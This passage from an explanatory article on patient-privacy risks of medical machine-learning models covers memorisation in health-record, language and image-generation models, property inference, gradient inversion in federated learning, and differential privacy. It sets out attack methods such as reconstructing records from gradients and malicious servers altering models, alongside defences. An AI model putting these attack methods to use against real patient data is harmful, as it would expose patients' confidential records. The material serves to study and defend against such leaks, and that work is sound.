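| 1,000 patients, deliberately overfitted | 1.000 | 0.500 |

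A score of 0.549 means the large model had memorised something, but too little to help an attacker much. At its best stage, it gave one of the labels a probability above 55% for 52,840 training patients, and that label was correct for 58% of them. It gave a label a probability above 75% for only two patients, and was correct for one of them. The overfitted model gave the correct label a probability above 75% for 979 of its 1,000 patients.

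These results are compatible with the finding by Knolle and colleagues that an attacker can almost always detect certain patients, because a record can leave a detectable trace in a model even if an attacker cannot recover the record's contents. A random label is also an imperfect stand-in for a real diagnosis, which a model may retain more or less easily than a random label. The labels were in a second model, although it performed almost as well as the original on medical predictions.

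The large model memorised little, even though it had 49.5 million weights, or about 217 per patient, compared with five per patient for Delphi-2M. The ratio of weights to patients is therefore by itself a poor guide to memorisation.

### What this means for a small hospital

Hospital B has 1,000 patients, the same number the overfitted model was trained on. If B trained a large model on its own records for too long, the model could retain details of nearly all of them. B might not notice if it checked only the model's accuracy on those patients, which would look excellent.

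The overfitted model is a worst case, because Stibbe and colleagues overtrained it on purpose to check that their audit could detect strong memorisation. B can reduce the risk by choosing a smaller model and stopping training when the loss on held-out patients stops falling. The four-weight readmission model, for example, could not store 1,000 random labels however long B trained it.

B also can't rely on an audit done at a larger hospital, because the same model design could pass with A's data and fail with B's. Stibbe and colleagues did not test any dataset sizes between 1,000 and 228,508 patients. B can instead plant labels in its own records and train a test model. This takes only one extra training run, compared with 200 to measure membership inference for each patient.

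### Language models trained on doctors' notes

Clinical notes contain names, dates and family circumstances that coded records usually leave out. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this text a language model can reproduce. *Nature Communications* published the work in June 2026. For part of it, the researchers used records from the Yale New Haven Health System and deliberately left identifying details in.

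Researchers *fine-tuned* existing language models (trained them further) on 10,000 inpatient records to suggest diagnoses. One of the models, Llama-3-Instruct-8B, improved from 48.6% to 54.8% correct on its first suggestion. The researchers then gave it the opening of each training record and checked whether its continuation repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from the rest of the record.

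| Length of the opening | Matches before fine-tuning | Matches after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The original model (middle column) had presumably not been trained on these records. It still matched 7% of them when given a long opening, probably because hospital notes contain so much standard wording. The increase of about 21 points over that 7% is better evidence of memorisation than the 28% alone.

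In 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers checked each one against the patient's notes. Some matches, particularly ages, could be lucky guesses, and counting matches for patients held out of training would show how many. Names are much harder to guess, but some may not be patients' names, since notes also name the doctors who signed them.

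Li and colleagues also read 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the original notes. They found 30 identifying details that their automatic detection tool had missed and 98 other sensitive items. The 98 items included 19 mentions of alcohol, drug or tobacco use, but also 32 statements about which relative had supplied the medical history. Software that removes identifiers before training would probably miss some of the same details.

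Stopping training early reduced memorisation but did not prevent it. In another fine-tuned model, memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. The match rate was 7.5% after the seventh pass and 11.6% after the tenth, so a hospital that wanted the most accurate model would still have to accept some memorisation.

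#### An earlier test that found little

In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) had reached a more reassuring result. BERT is an older type of language model that fills in missing words. The researchers inserted invented patient names into hospital notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of MIMIC-IV, and trained BERT on the notes. They then gave the model a patient's name and asked which conditions the patient had.

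The basic model had an AUC of 0.61. Ranking conditions by how common they were, without using the patient's name, gave 0.93, so the model was of no use to an attacker. Adding the patient's name to every sentence of the training notes made little difference. The model also could not distinguish names it had seen from names it had not (AUC 0.51).

The two studies tested quite different attacks. In 2021, Lehman and colleagues mainly gave their model a patient's name, which appeared in very few sentences of the original notes. Li and colleagues at Yale supplied up to 500 tokens of the record, and their model was larger and designed to generate text. An employer who knows only a patient's name is closer to the first test, while someone with part of a discharge letter is closer to the second. Lehman and colleagues warned that larger models and models that generate text might leak more, and advised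 researchers to release only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

#### Repeated text and later training

Removing duplicate notes from the training data may not prevent memorisation. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) shows that language models also memorise text by combining similar passages. A near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and standard deduplication tools leave near-duplicates in place. This could be a particular problem in hospitals, where doctors often copy the previous day's note and change a few lines.

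Memorised text can also survive later training. Li and colleagues took a model trained on medical guidelines, fine-tuned it on exam questions and compared the passages it reproduced before and after. When the models were prompted with 500-token openings, 87% of the passages reproduced by either version were reproduced by both. Much of this text was harmless, such as a website's standard disclaimer. But if A trains a language model on its notes and B fine-tunes it, B's training may not erase what the model retained about A's patients.

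### Image generators that copy scans

Some hospitals want to share artificial scans instead of real ones. They train an image generator on their patients' scans, then publish its output or the generator itself. Many of these generators are *diffusion models*, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears.

In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on four sets of scans. They generated as many artificial scans as there were training scans and checked them for copies, including rotated or slightly altered ones. Where the table gives a range, they tested two models.

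| Training scans | Training scans copied | Artificial scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|
| 242 CT scans of heart arteries | 41–44% | 83–92% |
| 904 MRI scans of knees | 40–48% | 76–87% |
| 1,000 MRI scans of brains | 25–31% | 37–51% |
| 10,000 X-rays | 33% | 55% |

On average, the models copied 37.2% of the training scans, and 68.7% of the artificial scans were copies. An attacker would not need to know anything about a patient to obtain these images.

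The figures depend on what counts as a copy. Dar and colleagues set the cut-off so that 5% of training scans would have a "copy" among real scans from a separate validation set. Some matches are therefore coincidences, but the 33% for X-rays is far above 5%, even though the artificial and validation sets were the same size. A person who checked samples by eye mostly agreed with the automatic labels. Some copies kept the overall structure but lost fine details, especially in the knee scans.

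A copied scan has no name on it, but someone who holds another scan of the same patient may be able to match the two. Publishing the artificial scans could then expose the patient almost as much as publishing the original.

A *generative adversarial network*, an older design, made X-rays of reasonable quality with essentially no copies of its training scans, though radiologists preferred the X-rays from the diffusion model. Diffusion models copied less when they had more training data, used smaller networks or were trained on randomly altered scans. Training them for too long increased copying.

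### Facts about a whole group of patients

A model can also reveal facts about the training patients as a group, such as what share of them have HIV. Researchers call this *property inference*. It usually concerns the hospital more than any one patient, because the hospital may not want a competitor or insurer to know what kinds of patients it treats. It can affect individuals too if the group is very small or nearly everyone in it has the condition.

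Anyone with the readmission model can read such a fact from its weights. The weight b is −2.0, which means that about 12% of A's 70-year-old patients with normal creatinine and no recent stay return within 30 days. A can't easily hide this, because the model's purpose is to predict readmission. A has more reason to object if a model reveals something unrelated to its task.

In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) studied language models trained on conversations between patients and doctors. They tried to work out from the models what share of the patients were female and what shares of the conversations were about mental disorders, digestive disorders and childbirth.

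The simpler of the two attacks only requires the ability to query the model. The attacker enters an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", collects many generated conversations and counts how many have the property of interest. If 75 of 1,500 generated conversations concerned a mental disorder, the attacker would estimate that 5% of the training conversations did too. This worked well when the model had learned to write both the patient's and the doctor's words.

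A model trained to write only the doctor's replies may reveal little about facts that appear mainly in the patient's messages, such as the patient's sex. To estimate how common such a trait is in the training data, Huang and colleagues trained comparison models on datasets with different known proportions of, for example, female patients. They measured how the frequency of certain words in the models' output varied with that proportion, then used this relationship to estimate the proportion in the target model's training data. The attacker needs similar conversations and must know how the developers trained the target. A partner hospital might have both, but the attack takes a lot of computing power. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes a version with 35 comparison models for each dataset.

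Tests of whether a model has memorised individuals will not detect this kind of leak, because a model could behave identically on the records of training and held-out patients and still reveal the share of A's patients who have HIV.

### Which models reveal most

The table ranks types of model by how much researchers recovered about individual training patients and how little an attacker needed to know. The order is approximate because the studies measured different things, and the differences between the last three rows are small.

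| Type of model | What came out | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour model, or support vector machine with a curved boundary | Training records, which are part of the file | The file |
| Diffusion model trained on 242 to 10,000 scans (Dar and colleagues) | Copies of 25% to 48% of training scans | The ability to generate images |
| Health-record model overfitted to 1,000 patients (Stibbe and colleagues) | Almost every planted label | The patient's record up to the label |
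| Language model fine-tuned on 10,000 identifiable records (Li and colleagues) | Long matches in 2% to 31% of outputs, against 0% to 9% before fine-tuning | The first 50 to 500 tokens of the record |
| Warfarin regression trained on 2,644 patients (Fredrikson and colleagues) | The right version of a gene 3 points more often than for other patients | The patient's dose and background |
| Health-record model trained on 228,508 patients (Stibbe and colleagues) | Planted labels slightly more often than by chance | The patient's record up to the label |
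| BERT trained on hospital notes (Lehman and colleagues) | No reliable link between names and conditions | The patient's name |

The four-weight readmission model would probably rank below all of these. Delphi-2M most resembles the health-record model trained on 228,508 patients, but it was trained on more people and has far fewer weights. It may have memorised little as a result, but its developers would need to audit it to find out.

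## Recovering records from gradients and model updates

A finished model reflects all its training patients and many training steps. In federated learning, each site also sends updates during training, and a single update may depend on far fewer patients. *Gradient inversion* means reconstructing training records from a gradient or an update. The attacker is usually an *honest-but-curious server*, a coordinator that follows the training protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. The server has the current weights and, without extra protection, each site's update. With only two hospitals, either one can try the same attack on the other.

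### One patient's gradient

A version of the readmission model might use a patient's age in years, creatinine level and number of prior admissions. Hospital B computes a gradient from one patient, who is 71 and has a creatinine of 1.8 and three prior admissions. The model gave this patient a 60% risk, and the patient returned to hospital. The error (predicted probability minus outcome) is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

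Each entry in the gradient is the error multiplied by an input. The constant term b, or *bias*, has no input, so its entry is just the error.

| Weight | Input | Gradient entry | Entry divided by the bias entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (b) | 1 | −0.4 | 1 |
| Age | 71 | −28.4 | 71 |
| Creatinine | 1.8 | −0.72 | 1.8 |
| Prior admissions | 3 | −1.2 | 3 |

The server receives only the gradient entries, but it can recover the patient's exact record with one division per weight. The sign of the error also reveals the outcome, because the error is negative only if the patient returned.

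Sending B's changed weights instead would not protect the patient. After one training step, each weight has changed by its gradient entry times the learning rate, and the learning rate cancels out in the division.

### How a batch blurs the answer

Sites normally average the gradient over a *batch* of patients. Suppose B adds a second patient, aged 83, with a creatinine of 1.1 and one prior admission. The model gave this patient a 30% risk, and the patient did not return, so the error is 0.3.

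| | Bias | Age | Creatinine | Prior admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient's gradient | −0.40 | −28.4 | −0.72 | −1.2 |
| Second patient's gradient | 0.30 | 24.9 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Average | −0.05 | −1.75 | −0.195 | −0.45 |
| Average divided by its bias entry | 1 | 35 | 3.9 | 9 |

The division now describes a 35-year-old with a creatinine of 3.9 and nine prior admissions, who does not exist. In general, it gives

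Σ (error × input) / Σ error

This is an average of the patients' inputs, weighted by their errors. If both patients had returned, the result would have fallen between their real values. Here the errors have opposite signs, so the result is well outside that range.

The server has to work out eight facts (three inputs and an outcome for each of the two patients) from four numbers, so many different pairs of patients would fit. If B used all its 1,000 patients for every gradient, 100 rounds would give the server 400 numbers about 4,000 facts, which is generally too few to work out individual records.

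With a neural network, the server receives many more numbers. Each unit in a *fully connected layer* computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and adds a bias, much as a regression does, with its own weights and bias. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that one record's gradient is enough to recover the exact input to such a layer, unless the gradient is zero throughout. In networks that take tables of patient data, the first layer is often fully connected.

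Combining patients in a batch does not always hide their individual records. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that each unit's gradient gives a different weighted average of the inputs. Many networks use units that switch off for some inputs, and a patient's record contributes nothing to the gradient of a unit that is off for that record. If only one patient's record in the batch switches a unit on, dividing the unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns that exact record. An honest-but-curious server can therefore recover some records without interfering in the training.

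The last layer can also reveal a record's correct answer, or *label*. In a model that chooses between several diagnoses, the error is negative only for the correct one. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) showed in *iDLG* that a single record's gradient therefore always reveals its label in classifiers trained in the usual way. If the label is a diagnosis, whoever runs the server learns sensitive information without reconstructing the rest of the record. The method is less reliable when several patients in a batch share a diagnosis, which often happens in medicine because many models distinguish only a few conditions.

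### Searching for a record that fits

Images usually enter a network through *convolutional layers*, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture, and simple division does not work on them. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, used a search instead:

1. The attacker makes up a random image and label.
2. It computes the gradient that this invented record would produce with the current weights.
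3. It measures the difference between this gradient and the one the site sent.
4. It changes the invented record slightly to reduce the difference, then repeats from step 2.

Written as a formula, the attacker looks for the record (x′, y′) that minimises

‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖²

where g is the gradient from the site and ∇L(x′, y′) is the gradient of the invented record. Training adjusts the weights to fit the records, while this attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the record.

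Zhu and colleagues recovered almost exact copies of small pictures, including faces, and most of the wording of three sentences. They also recovered up to eight pictures from one averaged gradient. But they had made the search easier by replacing the networks' usual on-off units with smooth ones, and the networks had random weights because training had not started.

Geiping and colleagues attacked larger, trained networks. They compared the direction of the shared gradient with that of the reconstruction's gradient and ignored their lengths, because gradients become very short as a model improves. They also favoured images with little random speckle. The attack recovered recognisable photographs from a trained network with 152 layers, but the results varied greatly. A photograph of fish came out clearly, while one of a black swan revealed almost nothing. Some reconstructions had features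 typical of the training photographs, such as an owl's unusually large eyes, so a convincing detail may not come from the original.

Another test used the averaged gradients of 100 small pictures. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few still showed what was in the original. As with membership inference, an average result can hide a few badly exposed records.

Later work found that these attacks depended on information the server might not have. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that the leading attacks required the attacker to know the labels and certain averages that the network calculates from each batch. Without both, the attacks worked only on low-resolution images.

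### Medical images

Those averages come from *batch normalisation*, a step in many image networks that rescales the network's internal values using their mean and variance over the current batch. The network also keeps running averages of these statistics, which sites often send to the server with their weights.

Earlier attacks assumed that the statistics stayed fixed, but these statistics normally change during training. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) showed that the changes make the earlier attacks impractical and presented an attack that works despite them. The attacker reads the running averages and looks for images that would produce both these averages and the site's update. The attack can use the total change in the weights after a full pass through a site's data. The researchers, who work at the chipmaker NVIDIA,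 recovered medical images from sites they classed as "high-risk". The attack became harder when a site took more training steps before sending its update.

For chest X-rays, the search started from another chest X-ray rather than random noise. Chest X-rays look broadly alike, so a reconstruction can resemble a patient's scan partly because of where the search began. Measuring what the update revealed would require comparing the reconstruction with both the starting image and the patient's real scan.

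Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025) argue in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* that batch statistics are especially revealing in medicine. Images in a medical dataset vary less than everyday photographs, so their statistics are more stable and a better guide to each image.

The evidence is mixed on when during training updates leak the most. In *CENSOR*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested five attacks on updates that were each computed from a single everyday image, and most worked only in the first few rounds. Jiang and colleagues point to earlier work in which leakage grew during training because the batch statistics became more accurate. They also say that starting from an already trained model, as is common in medical imaging, increases leakage early in training. A hospital therefore can't assume that its updates are safe after the first few rounds.

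### Tests on modern vision models

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an honest-but-curious server could reconstruct images from the kinds of model now in use. The researchers expanded the paper in 2026 and published the attack code as part of LeakPro. Five of the seven work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated-learning software.

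The tests gave the attacker most of the advantages it could have. The server received each site's update separately and had the correct labels. In most tests, each update came from one training step on one image. For the tests on modern classifiers, the researchers chose the most easily reconstructed of five photographs, then attacked each model 30 times with different settings.

They also improved the attack on batch normalisation. With the usual settings, a running average after one training step is 90% of the old value and 10% of the value for the new batch. The server sent out the old value itself, so it can calculate

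batch value = 10 × new running average − 9 × old running average

For example, if the running average moves from 2.00 to 2.05, the batch value was 10 × 2.05 − 9 × 2.00 = 2.5. The server can thus recover the site's exact statistics, even though the running average consists mostly of the server's old values.

The table shows whether the attack recovered a recognisable image. Full-size photographs measured 224 × 224 pixels and small ones 32 × 32.

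| Model | Images per update | Recognisable image? |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T, full-size photographs | 1 | Partly |
| Swin-T, full-size photographs | 2 | No |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16, full-size photographs | 1 | No |
| Swin-T and SwinV2-T, adapted for small photographs | 1 | Yes |
| ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16, adapted for small photographs | 1 | No |
| ResNet-18 with normalisation before each convolution, small photographs | 16 | Yes |
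| ResNet-18 with normalisation after each convolution, small photographs | 16 | No |
| Three object detectors (YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR) | 1 | No |

The second ResNet-18 and YOLOv8-nano became vulnerable when the site used fixed normalisation statistics, which is not how people normally train them. Even then, the attack recovered only faint shapes for YOLOv8-nano.

To find out why attacks failed, Valadi and colleagues started from random noise and moved step by step towards the real image. At each step, they checked whether any of ten random changes of the same size would have improved the match with the site's gradient more than the step towards the real image did. For the object detectors in normal training, at least one random change was better 88% to 97% of the time, so the gradient gave the search almost no direction. For two of the classifiers, the gradient pointed towards the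 real image but the attack still failed, probably because many different images matched the gradient about equally well.

Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstructing images this way "appears improbable" in modern, performance-optimised vision models, even from an update based on one image. Their results support this for the models they tested, though they used only one target per setting and judged success partly by eye. A hospital that averages its gradients over dozens of scans would be even harder to attack.

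### Stronger attacks and other kinds of data

The conclusion does not cover attackers who use a *learned prior*, which is outside knowledge from a model trained on similar images. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, found that a gradient is often not enough to reconstruct an image, but that an image generator can supply much of the missing information. The attacker searches only among realistic images that the generator can produce. An attacker without a suitable generator can train one on the gradients received over many rounds.

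Chen and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Inversion Transcript*, trained a model to turn gradients directly into images. The attacker sends known images through one compromised site, records the gradients and trains the model on these pairs. The attacker needs to know the network's design but not its weights. Chen and Liu tested the attack on everyday photographs and faces, not on medical scans.

Recent work on chest X-rays gives a much less reassuring result than Valadi and colleagues' tests. In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (November 2026) compared five attacks on an unprotected model. They measured the structural similarity between each reconstructed image and the original, with identical images scoring 1. Three older attacks scored between 0.17 and 0.33, but two that used generative networks scored 0.76 and 0.95. Each update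 came from a batch of 16 X-rays, so averaging over a small batch did not prevent close copies.

Ren and Zhang deliberately chose a vulnerable model, a ResNet-18 with smooth units like those in Zhu and colleagues' early tests, and each site took only one training step per round. A vulnerable model was a reasonable choice because they were testing defences. The experiment shows that a better attack can recover far more from the same update, but it does not show that the attack would work on a typical hospital's model.

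A generator can also produce a convincing but false image. In tests by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, one attack reconstructing bird photos returned sharp pictures of birds, but they all looked alike and did not match the originals. The attack had recovered the label and generated a typical example. With X-rays, the server's operator might learn that a patient had pneumonia but get a realistic scan that is not of any real patient.

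Valadi and colleagues warn that medical-imaging projects often use small networks, low-resolution images or designs that normalise before each convolution, all of which resemble the set-ups they found vulnerable. A hospital should therefore test its own model before relying on their general conclusion.

They also tested only images, and they leave open whether their conclusions apply to other kinds of data, such as the tables of patient data used in the Swedish readmission project. *TabLeak* (2022) describes an attack designed for tables. When the attacker knew the labels, the attack recovered records with 99.8% accuracy from updates based on one record and 97.9% from updates based on four, compared with 35% and 37% for random guessing. Zhu and colleagues' original method did nearly as well with one record but reached only 52% with four, so the better attack removed much of the protection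 that combining four records had provided.

A batch of four is still far smaller than a hospital would normally use. But the last batch in a pass through a site's data may contain only one or two leftover patients. If the site sends a gradient after every batch, these patients are much more exposed than the rest.

### Servers that alter the model

A *malicious server* breaks the protocol. It can change the model it sends out so that the sites' updates reveal more about their patients.

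*MedLeak* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack of this kind on public collections of chest X-rays, brain scans and medical text. From a single round of training, the server recovered hundreds of images within seconds, most of them almost indistinguishable from the originals. It also recovered dozens of text passages, some hundreds of words long. The server needed a similar public dataset to prepare the attack. The attack worked even when the server could see only the sum of the sites' updates, so secure aggregation would not have stopped it.

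This threat matters most when hospitals have little reason to trust the server's operator, who may be one of their partners, or when an outsider could break into the server.

Sites can check the model before they train it. The attack in *MedLeak* changes the model's structure, which a site could notice by comparing the model with the agreed design. Other attacks change only the weights and are harder to spot. Carletti and colleagues developed checks for these and tested them on four recent attacks, including some that their developers had called hard to detect. The checks look for very unlikely patterns in the weights and for sudden changes in the loss or gradients. A site can run them with its own data and a copy of the last model it trained, without changing the training protocol. They detected the attacks effectively across several set-ups.

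Wang and Li (2025) similarly argue in *Hear No Evil* that an attack of this kind cannot both recover data very well and stay hidden in realistic federated learning, and that basic monitoring will often reveal it.

But these checks help only if hospitals run them, and if software automatically trains whatever model arrives, nobody has a chance to inspect it first. An attack can succeed in one round of training, so a site that notices a problem after sending its update may already have disclosed patient records. Both studies tested known attacks, and an earlier detection method had already failed against some newer ones.

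### What a transferred model reveals about its training steps

When hospital A transfers a trained model to hospital B, B receives the final weights but none of the gradients that produced them. B can compute gradients with the model, but only for records it enters itself, so it would need A's records to get A's gradients.

The finished model reveals some information about the gradients at the end of training. When the readmission model fits A's data as well as it can, the average gradient is zero. The patients' errors then add up to zero, so the average predicted risk equals A's readmission rate. The two are also equal among patients with raised creatinine. These group averages do not reveal individual records.

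B learns more if it knows the weights from which A started. Then it can calculate

finished weights − starting weights = −learning rate × (sum of the gradients from all steps)

If B knows the weights A started from, it can subtract them from A's trained weights to get the accumulated update. B may know the starting weights because A began with a public model or with one that B had sent. Cyclical weight transfer between two hospitals always has this problem. B can also subtract one version of A's model from the next to get the update between them.

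Researchers have recovered images from the difference between a model's weights before and after training, though mostly when very few images contributed to it. Geiping and colleagues reconstructed one small picture equally well after 100 training steps on it, because every step repeated much the same information. With eight pictures and five passes through them, the reconstructions were much less accurate but still revealed something. The NVIDIA researchers also used a difference in weights to recover medical images from a site's full pass through its data.

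None of these experiments tried to separate the contributions of 10,000 patients over a full training run. To do that, B would have to reproduce A's training closely, including the number of steps and the learning rate, while guessing every record at once. Training on different patients also mixes their contributions, which does not happen when every step uses the same picture. For a large model that A trained from an undisclosed random start, membership inference and memorisation are more realistic threats than gradient inversion.

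Frequent new versions are riskier, because each difference may depend on only a few new patients. In principle, B could even recover one patient from two versions of the readmission model. Suppose A adds a single patient to its records and retrains the model until it fits as well as possible. The old patients' gradients added up to zero at the old weights. At the new weights, they must exactly cancel the new patient's gradient. For a small change in the weights, this gives approximately

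new patient's gradient = −H × (new weights − old weights)

Here H is a table of numbers that describes how quickly the old patients' total gradient changes as the weights change. B does not have A's records, but it can estimate H from its own heart-failure patients. B then divides each entry of the result by the bias entry, as the server did with the 71-year-old's gradient, to estimate the new patient's inputs.

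The estimate would be rough if A's and B's patients differed much, and adding several patients at once would mix their data together. Publishing the weights to two decimal places would usually hide the patient too, because one patient among 10,000 typically changes these weights by a few thousandths at most. B has a much better chance of recovering the patient's record if A sends the full-precision file after every new admission.

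## Protections and what they cost

Patient information can leak through the messages that hospitals exchange during training, the weights of the finished model, or the model's answers to queries. Most protections deal with only some of these leaks, so hospitals may need more than one.

| Protection | What it does | Leak it limits | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Adds noise so that one patient cannot change the model much | Membership inference and memorisation in any trained model, and gradient inversion if each site adds its own noise | Facts about whole groups of patients |
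| Secure aggregation | Shows the server only the sum of the updates | Gradient inversion by the server in federated learning | The finished model |
| Homomorphic encryption | Lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read | The server's view of updates, or of patients' details in a query service | The result, once someone decrypts it |
| Hardware enclave | Runs a program in memory that the machine's owner cannot read | The operator's view of pooled records, updates or queries | Whatever the program sends out |
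| Limits on queries and output | Gives users fewer or less detailed answers | Copying of a large model through a query service | Attacks that need only one query |
| PATE | Trains a new model on noisy votes from many others | Membership inference and memorisation in a transferred model | The votes, to whoever counts them |

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much one person's data can change what a hospital releases. Suppose hospital A trains one model on all its patients' records and another with one patient's records left out. If training involves randomness, each run could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires any given result to be almost equally likely in both runs, no matter which patient the hospital leaves out.

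*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) gives the formal definition. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one entry and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) allows for rare failures. A method that published each patient's record with probability δ would still meet the definition, so δ should be much smaller than 1 divided by the number of patients. With 10,000 patients and a δ of 0.00001, such a method would have about a 10% chance of publishing at least one patient's record.

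#### The limit on membership inference

A membership attack examines a model and either flags a patient as a member or does not. Let S be the set of all models that would lead the attack to flag this patient. If the patient was in the training data, the chance of getting a model in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If not, it is the false-positive rate. The definition therefore becomes

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

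With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack can correctly identify at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, of the people whose records were used in training. With ε = 8, the same formula gives 2,981%, which sets no limit. Applying the definition instead to the models for which the attack would not flag a person gives a limit of 99.97%, which is hardly more useful.

The table leaves out δ and assumes a false-positive rate of 1%. Its last two columns give the highest chance that a flagged person was in the training data, for two levels of prior suspicion.

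| ε | Most members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Flag correct, 1% prior chance | Flag correct, 50% prior chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 55% | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 50% | 99% |

These limits hold even if the attacker has the weights, unlimited computing power and every other patient's record. They also hold against attacks that nobody has invented yet, a guarantee that testing cannot provide. But they do not cover what an attacker could infer without the patient's record, such as a gene variant inferred from a warfarin dose.

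### Private training step by step

The usual method is *differentially private stochastic gradient descent*, or DP-SGD. It changes an ordinary training step as follows:

1. The hospital picks a random batch of patients and computes each patient's gradient separately.
2. It measures the length of each gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit C. This is called *clipping*.
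3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every entry and divides by the batch size. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ × C.
4. It changes the weights as usual, and an *accountant* program updates the total ε spent so far.

Take the 71-year-old whose gradient was −0.4 for the bias, −28.4 for age, −0.72 for creatinine and −1.2 for prior admissions. Its length is about 28.4. With C = 1, clipping reduces the entries to roughly −0.014, −0.999, −0.025 and −0.042. Dividing the age entry by the bias entry still gives 71, so clipping alone protects nobody. It only sets a maximum for each patient's contribution, so that the hospital knows how much noise it needs. (The hospital should also rescale age before training, or age will take up almost the whole clipped gradient.)

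In a batch of 500 patients with σ = 1.5, one patient can change the average gradient by at most 1/500, or 0.002, while the noise in each entry is typically 1.5/500, or 0.003. The noise can therefore hide any one patient's contribution. If hundreds of patients' gradients move a weight in the same direction, their combined effect can be many times larger than the noise, and the model can still learn from it.

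Larger models are harder to train with clipped gradients and added noise. Each weight gets its own noise, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, while the maximum length of each patient's clipped gradient stays the same. The noise is about twice as long for four weights as for one, and about 7,000 times as long for 49.5 million.

#### Counting the total

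Every training step uses some of the privacy budget, and so does every later model trained on the same patients' records. If A releases two versions of its model, each with ε = 1, the combined guarantee against someone who holds both is weaker, at ε = 2.

A hospital should therefore ask for the total ε, because the figure for one part of the training can be misleadingly small. In *Inclusive Federated Learning Through Compliance-Weighted Noise Allocation in Healthcare AI*, Parampottupadam, Coşğun and colleagues (2025) trained models on chest X-rays and breast ultrasound images with 16 simulated sites. The ε for a single pass through the protected data was 2 to 6. After about 800 passes, the total was about 513 for the X-rays and 1,434 for the ultrasound images.

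Even those totals covered only a small dataset held by the server, which did the private training, so the sites' own patients had no formal guarantee. In federated learning, each site can instead clip its patients' gradients and add noise before it sends anything. The guarantee then covers the site's updates as well as the finished model, even if there are only two hospitals and one subtracts its own update from the combined update to find the other's.

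### Protecting a record, a patient or a hospital

The "entry" in the definition of differential privacy can be one record, all of a patient's records or all of a hospital's records. The same ε gives much weaker protection if it applies only to a single record. If a patient has ten electrocardiograms (ECGs) in the training data and each has a guarantee of ε = 1, the guarantee for the patient may be as weak as ε = 10.

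In the patient-level membership tests described earlier, Knolle and colleagues found that when ε was 1, some patients were easier to detect than the record-level limit allowed. The guarantee still held, because that limit does not apply to patients with several records.

*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the two kinds of protection. The researchers studied whether training a model on a patient's old tests changes its predictions about that patient's new ones. In some cases, this training changed the predicted probability of a condition by more than 70 percentage points. Models trained on a patient's earlier records were also more likely to miss a condition that the patient had developed since. Memorisation can therefore lead to a wrong diagnosis even if nobody attacks the model.

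Record-level protection reduced this effect on ECGs but did not remove it, even at ε = 1. With patient-level protection on one ECG collection, the researchers detected no affected new records at ε = 1, 10 or 100, and only two at ε = 1,000. With the same protection on a larger collection, they detected none at any of these values of ε.

Keeping only each patient's most recent ECG provided patient-level protection, but it cut the smaller training collection from 475,512 records to 146,332. Discarding so much data makes a model less accurate, so better methods would probably lose less accuracy. Patient-level protection can also fail if a patient appears under two identities or has close relatives in the data. A patient treated at both hospitals A and B needs a combined privacy budget, because each hospital's ε covers only its own records.

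Protecting a whole hospital is much harder. It would hide whether hospital B took part, and therefore also facts about B's patients as a group, such as the share who have HIV. But the noise would have to be large enough to hide B's entire contribution, and in a federation of two hospitals, that much noise would obscure most of what the model could learn. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (Tertulino, 2025) estimates that simple hospital-level protection for five sites would produce an ε between 100,000 and 1,000,000.

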